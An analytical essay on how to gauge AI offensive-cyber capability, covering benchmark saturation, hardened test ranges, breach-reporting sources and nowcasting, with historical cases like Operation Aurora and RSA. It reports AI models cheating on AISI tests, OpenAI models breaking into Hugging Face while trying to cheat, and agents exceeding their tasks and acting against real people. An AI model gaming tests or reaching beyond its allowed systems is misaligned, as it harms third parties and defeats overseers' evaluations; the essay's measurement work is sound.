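The two estimates rest on different data. The May post came out before the results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and it used AISI's figures for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch agrees was close to GPT-5.5. The post also used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash a program using a flaw that the tester has described. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, both about where the trend predicted. Epoch suspects that the top CyberGym scores are already near the maximum, so a much better model would score only slightly higher. If a crash from any flaw counts, the best models already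 cause one in over 95 percent of tasks, so many of their lost points may come from unclear instructions.

Epoch's figure is better for this reason, but the gap between estimates of under one month and seven months is a reason to be cautious about the method. The size of the jump depended on two tests that were only weeks old. If nobody had built them that spring, the index would have shown a smaller jump for the same model.

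AISI's estimates moved about as much. It measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that AISI could not determine the new pace. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

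### RAND's retest

Tests of a model alone don't measure what a person could do with it. RAND gave novices and more technical participants, some with a background in security, eight hours and chatbots running the leading models of August 2025. Participants struggled, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. The agents were Anthropic's publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models working through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. They solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person at the keyboard did little except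 deal with stuck processes. One agent found that a different model had already got partway into the target, and saved time by continuing from there.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That inference is reasonable, but the retest included no novices, so it does not measure how many would succeed. It also changed both the model and the software around it, so it can't separate their effects. The first study was probably right about chatbots, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly misled within eight months. Agents removed the slowest part of the process, in which a person tried to follow advice they did not fully understand.

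The result supports the prediction that more people will become able to attack weak targets, such as ordinary organizations. RAND's challenges have little bearing on peak capability because they used passive, vulnerable systems.

### Tests that become too easy

A test stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, and security tests now reach that point very quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater of Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to probe its customers' defenses, said that by the end of 2025 the firm considered public security benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on Cybench in April 2026, and ExploitBench, which was new in the spring, was fully solved by September.

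This is a serious defect in a leading indicator, because the score stops rising just when ability is greatest. Testers have repeatedly replaced old tests with harder ones, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Epoch's index reduces this problem by linking old tests to new ones. When AISI measures task length, it instead limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task, because without that limit the success rates are too high for it to calculate a length. The published trend therefore understates what an attacker could do with more tokens. On AISI's ranges, models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

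Cheating can inflate scores, because a model gets credit for a skill it did not use if the tester doesn't notice. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, and The Decoder reports that all five took forbidden shortcuts, in between 7.8 percent (Mythos Preview) and 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4) of runs. However, criminals aren't bound by a test's rules, so a model that ignores the intended route and finds an easier one may be more dangerous than its score without cheating suggests.

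### Targets that fight back

In most of these tests nobody is defending the system, which is the more important weakness when using them to judge the threat to elite defenders. AISI wrote in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI repeated the warning when it compared open and closed models on the same ranges.

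Detection is among the most important layers of defense at an intelligence agency or a large technology company. Success on a test that leaves it out could rise from 10 to 90 percent while the real chance of breaching such an organization stayed close to zero.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows in the most detail how unevenly skills have grown. Its FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw, so a model may have to find a new one. CyScenarioBench tests models on multi-stage attacks, and a third set of tests covers individual skills.

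| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Single skills: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a common browser. But the results that matter most to elite defenders are that it was no better at avoiding detection and that Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. I would not rely too heavily on the labels, though.

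Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the "elite" label may not match actual difficulty exactly.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, is the best public attempt at a hardened target. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It follows many recommended security practices, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

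AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range the first time AISI tested them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Even with so few runs, 12 out of 12 is strong evidence of a high success rate, since a model with a true rate of 78 percent would achieve it only about one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

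Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, so it addresses the objection about defenses except for the part about people. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. There was no security team, and neither a human nor an AI responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI did not try larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide, any of which might have helped the attacker.

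Other tests with active defenses gave mixed results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defensive software on the target machines, and models sometimes got past it. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 percent when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. Alias Robotics sells defensive AI, so it has an interest in that result, but a drop is plausible because a competent security team has plenty of time to notice an attacker that needs 15 hours.

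OpenAI considers both Astra models "Critical", and AISI said its results supported that view. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second ability. Irregular's lack of successes against fully hardened targets suggests that the first ability may still be limited, at least for GPT-6 Astra.

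### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

The next day, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do this was unsurprising. The break-in required several previously unknown flaws, and in tests, models had already found such flaws, built exploits for them and taken over simulated company networks. Irregular had seen GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI had also seen behavior that suggested a similar motive. When it accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to reach the systems that ran the test and set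 off a security alert.

Epoch's argument is good evidence that the scores apply outside the laboratory, because skills that models had shown on practice targets carried over to a real company. The argument is weaker as a prediction, because Epoch made it after the event and conceded that the details would have been hard to foresee. In June, Epoch had warned of more successful attacks if models like Mythos became widely available. But the Hugging Face attacker was a model that OpenAI was testing, not a criminal using a widely available model, and its success depended partly on how well OpenAI had contained it. Hacking scores don't measure containment, or what a model will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

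In a count of breaches, the event would have been just one more break-in at a technology company. It showed a gain in ability because OpenAI said who the attacker was.

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, so high scores on exploit-building tests would have predicted these incidents less well than internet access and weak supervision. At AISI, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around October 1 after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026).

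### Who attacks whom, and when

Attacks by criminals and states lagged behind the test scores. In late September, five months after Mythos Preview, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of early November, experts still had not seen exploitation of flaws rise in step with their discovery.

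Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The scores that had risen sharply in spring measured the ability to build difficult exploits, which these attackers did not need.

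Some of the delay might be predictable. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The Decoder reports that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones on AISI's individual tasks and about seven months behind on its ranges. Adding seven months to Mythos Preview's results of April 2026 would put open models of similar ability around November, but AISI warned against assuming this because its comparison did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's unusual jump.

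Even a correct date would only establish when attackers could get the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy apply equally to every company with a similar network, so they can't be used to predict which of those companies someone will attack. That depends on what the company has, who wants it, whether they can get a capable model with its safeguards off, and whether they already have an easier way in.

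## What breach records count, omit and report late

Researchers can test what a model is able to do, but they need records of real break-ins to learn which organizations attackers get into and how often. To calculate the rate ratio, they need the numbers of breaches and organizations in each group, the date of each break-in, and a definition of a breach that stays the same from year to year. No public source has all of this for elite defenders.

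The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, pools anonymized cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance brokers. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, covers only intrusions that Mandiant investigated for clients. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records what a random sample of businesses said had happened to them.

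Other records exist because laws require them. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose cyber incidents they judge material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Companies report these incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular financial reports, and can report others voluntarily under Item 8.01. A federal portal lists large breaches of Americans' health records, and every US state has a law on notifying people when an organization loses their personal data.

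In the European Union, the NIS2 directive makes companies and public bodies in important sectors report significant incidents to national authorities. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require similar reports. Insurers also have records of their customers' claims, though in Britain, for example, only 47 percent of businesses have any cyber insurance.

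| Source | Latest public figures | Who reports, and when | Number of organizations at risk | Can readers pick out elite defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 22,625 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Contributors, when they have a confirmed case | Unknown | No |
| Mandiant | Median dwell time of 14 days in 2025 | Mandiant, when a victim hires it | Unknown | No |
| US securities filings | 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 2026 | Listed companies, within four business days of judging an incident material | Available from public lists | Yes, if they are listed |
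| US health portal | A running list | Health organizations, when a breach affects 500 or more people | Not on the portal | By name, but few are in the sector |
| US state notices | Running lists in some states | Organizations that lose residents' personal data | Unknown | By name |
| DSIT | 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in 12 months | A random sample of 2,112 businesses, when interviewers ask | Known | No |
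| NIS2 | Summaries | Organizations in important sectors, starting within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Known to national authorities | No, but authorities can |
| CIRCIA | Summaries | Operators of critical infrastructure, within 72 hours | About 316,000, by CISA's 2024 estimate | No, but CISA can |
| Insurers' claims | Varies by insurer | Policyholders, when a loss is worth claiming for | Known to each insurer | No, but insurers can |

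In records that publicly name victims, organizations usually report a breach because it exposed personal data or threatened investors' money. A spy who copies source code or diplomatic messages may do neither, so the theft may go unreported.

### Breaches without a population

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. Its 22,625 breaches include 466 at organizations with more than 1,000 employees and 7,153 at smaller ones. Verizon doesn't know the victim's size for the other 15,006, two-thirds of the total. The gap is proportionally larger for government bodies, where it knows the size of only 165 of 2,410 victims. Contributors also leave out anything that could identify a victim, so nobody can tell a breach at a leading security firm from one at any other technology company.

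Verizon doesn't know how many organizations were at risk either. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, played a part in 48 percent of the breaches in its data, but Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, warns in an appendix that an organization should not take this figure as its own chance of being attacked. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it and a contributor learned enough about it.

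Changes in these percentages are easy to misread too. System intrusions, Verizon's category for complex attacks in which intruders work their way through a network, made up 36 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition and 61 percent in the 2026 edition. The share could rise that much without any increase in the number of system intrusions. For example, if 36 of 100 breaches are system intrusions and the other 64 fall to 23, the share rises to 61 percent.

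It is also unclear whose breach to count when attackers come in through a supplier, as they did in nearly half of Verizon's cases. In August 2025, according to Verizon, criminals used stolen access tokens for a product of Salesloft, a sales software company, to reach data that Google, Cisco and the security firm Zscaler kept with Salesforce. Counting victims would add three well-defended companies to the elite total, even though the attackers did not need to beat those companies' main defenses, while counting the systems where the break-in started would add one supplier.

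Mandiant learns more about each intruder, but it sees only victims that hire it. In *M-Trends 2026*, technology companies account for 17 percent of the firm's investigations and financial companies for 14.6 percent (Kutscher, 2026). Espionage groups rose from 8 percent of the attacking groups Mandiant observed in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025. Spying may well have increased, but the share would also have risen if more victims of spying had hired Mandiant or more victims of ordinary crime had hired a competitor. Mandiant may also miss breaches at elite defenders that have their own investigators.

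### One filing every four years

Company filings come closest to the data needed for the ratio, because they name the victim and researchers can find out how many companies the rule covers. But the number of filings depends heavily on how companies' lawyers read the rule. *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, counted 11 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by late March 2024. That May, Gerding (2024), who ran the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents and Item 8.01 for the rest. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a clear shift to Item 8.01 afterwards.

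*Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, gives the firm's count of companies that had filed under Item 1.05 as 26 as of February 2025. By May 2026 the total was 29, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). About three new companies a month filed in early 2024, compared with one every five months between February 2025 and May 2026. Anyone who didn't know about Gerding's statement might conclude that serious breaches had almost stopped.

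Another count of the same documents shows no such collapse. edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial database, had 71 entries from 48 companies by June 2026, and edgar.tools describes a steady two or three incidents a month since early 2024. Any difference in how the two lists treat amended filings can't explain why one has 48 companies and the other 29, because an amendment comes from a company that has already filed. The database uses AI to extract details from the filings, and the figure of 29 comes from a secondhand account of Debevoise's tracker, so either could contain mistakes. Researchers would have to check either count against the filings before using it.

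Even a complete count of breaches would be too small to reveal a doubling reliably. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that 74 companies had filed under one item or the other in about two years and five months. If the rule covers roughly 6,000 companies, and the best-defended companies file as often as the rest, a group of fifty would produce about one filing every four years. The earlier calculations assumed five breaches a year for such a group, and even at that rate an annual check missed a doubling almost half the time.

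Elite defenders may file less often than that, because many are very large. A breach that costs $50 million could matter to investors in a small company but hardly affect a company that earns $100 billion a year. The rule also lets a company delay disclosure if the US Attorney General determines that disclosing the breach would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. F5, which makes networking and security products, used this exception in 2025. It discovered in August that a state-backed group had had long-term access to its development systems, and it told the public in mid-October.

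Filings also reveal little about attackers' skill. Only one of the 71 entries in the edgar.tools database names a specific attacker, so a reader usually can't tell whether an intelligence service or a teenager with a stolen password breached the company.

### A survey that knows its population

The British survey avoids many of these problems because it starts from a list of businesses instead of a list of breaches. Interviewers reached 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and DSIT weighted the answers to represent the whole country. The survey found that 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as a year earlier. The margin of error was at most 2.6 percentage points.

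The figure was 69 percent among large businesses and 42 percent among micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, a ratio of 1.6. The Cyentia Institute, using public reports, found a ratio of about 1,200 between the largest and smallest companies. Cyentia's largest companies are far bigger than a typical large British business, but much of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. The survey includes phishing emails, which reach businesses of every size. Cyentia counts incidents that became public, and incidents at small businesses rarely do.

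A stricter definition again leaves few cases to compare. Only 3 percent of British businesses had suffered a cybercrime other than phishing. In a sample of this size, that is roughly sixty businesses, too few to say much about differences between groups.

The survey allows a rough version of the rate ratio for one sector with above-average technical skill. In 2024/2025, 43 percent of information and communication businesses were victims of cybercrime, compared with 20 percent of all businesses, a ratio of 2.2. A year later the figures were 22 and 19 percent, a ratio of 1.2. DSIT suggests that the sector's defenses against the most serious attacks could be getting stronger. I am cautious about that reading because the crimes were mostly phishing and the sector includes many small firms with no special security.

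Elite defenders hardly appear in this survey. It excludes public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it can't cover intelligence agencies. If fifty of the roughly 1.4 million businesses it represents were elite defenders, a simple random sample of 2,112 would have about a 7 percent chance of including any of them. DSIT deliberately interviews extra large and medium businesses, which improves the odds, but respondents are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any elite defenders took part.

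### Which way the omissions push

A company that monitors its network closely will notice intrusions that another would miss, so good security makes its record look worse in one respect. Fame has a similar effect, because journalists will report a minor incident at Google that they would ignore at a regional wholesaler, and databases built from public reports then include it. Both effects raise the rate ratio.

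Secrecy lowers the number of breaches on record. Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach its data than ones that victims announce. The most skilled intruders also choose valuable targets and hide well, so the best-defended organizations may miss a larger share of the attacks that best show peak hacking ability.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that elite companies, intelligence agencies and ordinary organizations all suffer breaches at the same rate:

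- Elite companies notice 80 percent of their breaches and disclose half of those, so the public learns of 40 percent.
- Agencies also notice 80 percent but disclose only a tenth of them, so the public learns of 8 percent.
- Ordinary organizations notice 40 percent and disclose 40 percent of those, so the public learns of 16 percent.

Elite companies would appear to be breached 2.5 times as often as ordinary organizations, and agencies half as often, although all three are actually breached equally often. These distortions would not matter if they stayed constant, but they can change. A single government decision to publish its agencies' breaches could multiply the number of reports without any change in attackers' ability.

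Estimates of how much victims withhold vary widely. In the British survey, 40 percent of the businesses that noticed a breach or attack told someone outside the organization about the most disruptive one. The public could have learned about the breach or attack from at most that share of businesses, since telling a bank or an IT supplier counts. According to a US Justice Department figure cited in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, victims report only 15 percent of cybercrime to law enforcement.

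Companies may be least willing to disclose the most informative breaches. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies announced with attacks they kept quiet until outsiders revealed them. Share prices fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that a company had kept quiet, and by 0.7 percent for attacks that companies disclosed. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. Their data predate the SEC's rule, which should have made it riskier to hide a serious breach, and the study could not cover attacks that never became public.

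### Finding out whether AI was involved

Most breach records don't include whether the attacker used AI, and investigators often can't tell. They may find signs of it, such as malware that sends requests to a language model while running, or activity too fast for a person. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers could fake or hide such signs, and many victims never investigate deeply enough to look for them. Usually only the victim, and sometimes a firm it hires, has the evidence. AI companies' usage logs can be much clearer, but they don't cover attackers who run open models on their own computers.

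The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, citing security analyses by AI companies. These companies have the best view of their own users, but they choose what to publish.

The evidence from 2025 suggests that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. Verizon, which worked with two Anthropic researchers on its report, found that less than 2.5 percent of observed AI-assisted malware used techniques with at most one known earlier example. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, because most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Both findings cover only attackers whom someone noticed, so they don't rule out that skilled groups used AI and left no sign of it.

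### From break-in to public report

Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Dwell times differ greatly between criminals and spies. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, and the attackers informed the victim in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. The median in espionage cases was 122 days, since spies try to stay hidden. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that spies install on network devices standard security software can't monitor, lasted an average of 393 days.

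Detection also tends to take longer when an outsider finds the intruder. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median of nine days before detection when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them.

These figures probably underestimate how long intrusions last, because they include only intrusions that someone has found. The error grows when attacks are increasing, because a larger share of intrusions are then recent, and the recent ones found so far are those that were discovered quickly. An increase in espionage could therefore shorten the recorded time to discovery even if detection had not improved. For example, if the number of new intrusions doubles every year and a hidden intrusion has the same chance of being discovered each day, a true median of 122 days would appear as about 91 days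 among the intrusions discovered in any given year.

A listed company may disclose an incident soon after discovering it. The 26 companies in *Cyber Disclosure* took an average of 7.88 business days from detection to disclosure, and a median of 4.5. The average excludes every company that decided its incident was not material. Health organizations have up to 60 days from discovery to report a large breach, and agencies can keep a breach classified for as long as the law allows.

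Annual reports add more delay. Verizon's latest data end on October 31, 2025. Verizon (2026) published them 200 days later, on May 19, 2026, and noted that they predated the latest advances in AI models. Mandiant's figures stop at the end of 2025, and DSIT finished its interviews in December 2025. As of December 2026, the newest edition of each report therefore covers only the period before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Figures for 2026 should arrive in spring 2027 if the publishers keep to their usual schedules.

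### How epidemiologists correct recent counts

Disease registers have the same problem. Someone who falls ill this week may not appear in the register until next month, so the latest weeks always make an outbreak seem to fade. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. They make a table with one row for each period in which people fell ill and one column for each later period in which reports arrived. The oldest rows are almost complete and show how quickly reports usually come in. If the register usually has 40 percent of a quarter's cases three months after the quarter ends, a count of 40 at that point suggests an eventual total of about 100. In general,

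estimated total = cases reported so far ÷ share usually reported by this stage

To apply this to breaches, suppose that the whole delay from break-in to public report is exponential with a median of six months. The chance that a breach is still hidden after *t* months is then 2^(−*t*/6). A breach on the first day of a quarter has a 29 percent chance of being public by the last day, while one on the last day has almost none. If breaches occur evenly through the quarter, the average is

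share public at the quarter's end = 1 − (1 − 2^(−1/2)) / (½ ln 2) ≈ 15 percent

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows what an observer would see if exactly 100 breaches occurred every quarter.

| Quarter ended | Breaches public so far | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 79 | 1.3 |
| 9 months ago | 70 | 1.4 |
| 6 months ago | 58 | 1.7 |
| 3 months ago | 40 | 2.5 |
| Today | 15 | 6.5 |

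A chart of these counts would make breaches appear to fall by four-fifths in a year, although the rate was steady. Multiplying each count by the number in the last column corrects this.

The correction works well for a disease with thousands of cases but badly for fifty elite defenders. If they suffer five breaches a year, that averages 1.25 a quarter, of which only 0.19 will be public when the quarter ends. In 82 percent of quarters, no breach will be public yet, so the estimate will be zero. If one breach is public, the estimate jumps to 6.5. The estimates average out to the true rate of 1.25 a quarter, but none is close to it.

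Delay also makes a doubling of the elite breach rate harder to detect. If every breach were reported immediately, a year's count would be enough to detect a doubling 54 percent of the time. With a median delay of six months, only 46 percent of the year's breaches will be public by the end of that year, and the chance of detecting the doubling drops to 31 percent. Waiting another year raises the chance to 50 percent.

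### Why the correction could go wrong

Late reports distort the rate ratio if delays differ between elite defenders and ordinary organizations. Delays are probably longer for elite defenders, because spies tend to stay hidden longer than criminals and are a larger part of the threat to them. Suppose the median delay is six months for elite defenders and one month for ordinary organizations. At the end of a quarter, 15 percent of that quarter's elite breaches and 58 percent of its ordinary ones will be public, so the reported ratio will be about one-fourth of its true value. Researchers would need a separate correction for each group, but there are too few elite cases to estimate one for that group.

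Analysts can't safely use detection times from other victims to correct for late discovery at the best-defended organizations. If detection times followed an exponential distribution with Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, an intrusion would have about four chances in a billion of going undetected for more than 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM cases. A correction based on that distribution would make last year's count of breaches at these organizations look complete while many of the most serious intrusions were still hidden.

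Nowcasting also assumes that present delays resemble past ones. If defenders start using AI to search their networks and the median delay falls from six months to three, the share of a quarter's breaches that are public by its end rises from 15 to 28 percent. The count nearly doubles even though attackers are no more successful. The same searches would also uncover old intrusions, and dating those by discovery instead of first access would make the false rise even larger. If AI instead helps intruders hide, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts, the correction for breaches not yet public will be too small.

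Researchers may be unable to assign a breach to a year because they don't know when the intrusion began. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, and Kutscher notes that victims of long intrusions then can't establish how the attacker first got in. Correcting for late reports also can't account for breaches that nobody ever discovers or discloses.

### What could be done with these sources

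None of the public sources is adequate for estimating the rate ratio today. The best substitute would compare fifty listed companies, chosen for the security measures they already had in place, with a group of ordinary listed companies. Researchers could search filings, state notices and news reports for breaches in both groups, read each account for signs of how hard the attack was, and update each year's data for at least two more years. This record would omit intelligence agencies and include so few breaches of the well-defended companies that only a very large change would be detectable.

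The national authorities that enforce NIS2 are better placed to calculate a ratio, because they have lists of the organizations the directive covers and receive reports naming victims. They could publish the ratio without identifying anyone. CISA could do the same with CIRCIA reports. Reporting deadlines of 24 or 72 hours would remove most of the disclosure lag, but not the months before a victim discovers a skilled intruder. NIS2 also exempts public bodies whose work is national security or defense, so the authorities would have no figures for intelligence agencies.

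## Google in 2009 and RSA in 2011

If breaches of the best-defended organizations are an early sign of growing hacking ability, they should come before a rise in similar attacks on others. The intrusion that Google disclosed in January 2010, which the security company McAfee named Operation Aurora, seems to fit this pattern.

### The break-in at Google

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), published on January 12, described a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" on the company's systems. Google had detected it in mid-December 2009 and said that it came from China, but did not say who was responsible. The intruders stole intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. Google believed that one of their main goals was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had largely failed. They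 reached only two Gmail accounts and saw little more than subject lines.

A more serious loss became public in April, when *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010) reported that the intruders had taken the source code of Gaia, which checks users' passwords for almost all of Google's services. They do not appear to have taken the passwords themselves. According to a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, the theft took less than two days. It began when an employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message, and the intruders moved from that computer to those of the developers in California.

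In May 2013, The Japan Times (2013) reported that the intruders had also reached a database containing years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders that covered Gmail users. China could have used the database to learn which of its agents American investigators were watching. Anyone who relied on Google's statement would have underestimated the breach's severity for more than three years.

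Google caught the intruders partly because of good timing. The journalist Nicole Perlroth writes in *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*, a 2021 book excerpted in Literary Hub, that Google had just added new alarms to its network. They went off so often that the intern who noticed the alarm for this intrusion at first blamed another intern. The link in the message led to a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google called in Mandiant, and about 250 employees eventually joined the investigation.

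The campaign's start date is less clear. Prince (2010), in *Google Attack Performed by 'Amateur' Botnet*, reported that the security firm Damballa had traced it to July 2009, when someone registered an internet address that the attackers later used to control infected machines. Damballa had relied on McAfee's description of the attack. McAfee corrected that description in March 2010, after finding that it included parts of an unrelated campaign against Vietnamese computer users. The July date may still be right, because Damballa saw the same address in use inside Google's network. Sophos' *Operation Aurora*, an analysis of the attackers' code, found parts with time stamps from May 2006, although the main program seemed no older than 2009.

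Estimates of the number of victims vary too. *Google China cyberattack part of vast espionage campaign, experts say*, a Washington Post report from January 2010, reported at least 34 victims, including Yahoo, Adobe, Symantec and Northrop Grumman. But *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) cited a person who said Yahoo did not think it had suffered the same attack, and Adobe did not know whether its intrusion was connected. After its correction, McAfee put the total at about two dozen companies.

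### From RSA to Lockheed Martin

RSA, a division of EMC, made SecurID tokens, small devices that generate a changing number that people enter when they log in. Dark Reading reported that RSA had more than 70 percent of the market for this kind of extra login check and had shipped about 25 million devices. On March 17, 2011, RSA announced that it had discovered an "extremely sophisticated" attack in progress and that the intruders had taken some information. According to *'Tricked' RSA Worker Opened Backdoor to APT Attack*, an employee had retrieved an email from a junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained a zero-day exploit for Adobe Flash.

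RSA told customers in *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* that nobody could attack them successfully with the stolen information alone, but that it could make SecurID less effective "as part of a broader attack". Eleven weeks later, on June 2, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a major US defense contractor (ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011)). Lockheed said it had stopped the attack and lost no data, but some security experts doubted it was revealing the full extent of the intrusion (SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach*). The Lockheed attack was the only confirmed use of the stolen information, though many people suspected that other defense contractors were also victims.

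The breach of RSA, an elite defender, did come before an attack on another organization. But the first breach helped cause the second, so RSA's customers could see the danger from what the thieves had taken and did not need a breach rate to recognize it. The attackers also went from one well-defended target to another, which is little evidence of whether ordinary organizations would be next.

EMC (2011) told investors about the RSA breach under Item 8.01 and did not expect it to have a material effect on the company's financial results. If a company made the same judgment about a breach today, a count of Item 1.05 filings would omit it.

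### Intrusions that began in 2006

Over the next two years, many more people recognized that states were spying on companies. In January 2013 The New York Times disclosed that Chinese hackers had been in its systems, and Krebs on Security (2013) reported that The Washington Post had spent much of 2012 dealing with suspected Chinese spies. On February 19, 2013, Mandiant's *APT1: Exposing One of China's Cyber Espionage Units* traced the theft of data from 141 organizations in 20 industries to a single group, which it called APT1. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the Chinese military, based in Shanghai. Lemos (2013), in *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks*, described this as the first time security experts had publicly tied such an ongoing campaign to China's military. China called Mandiant's report groundless.

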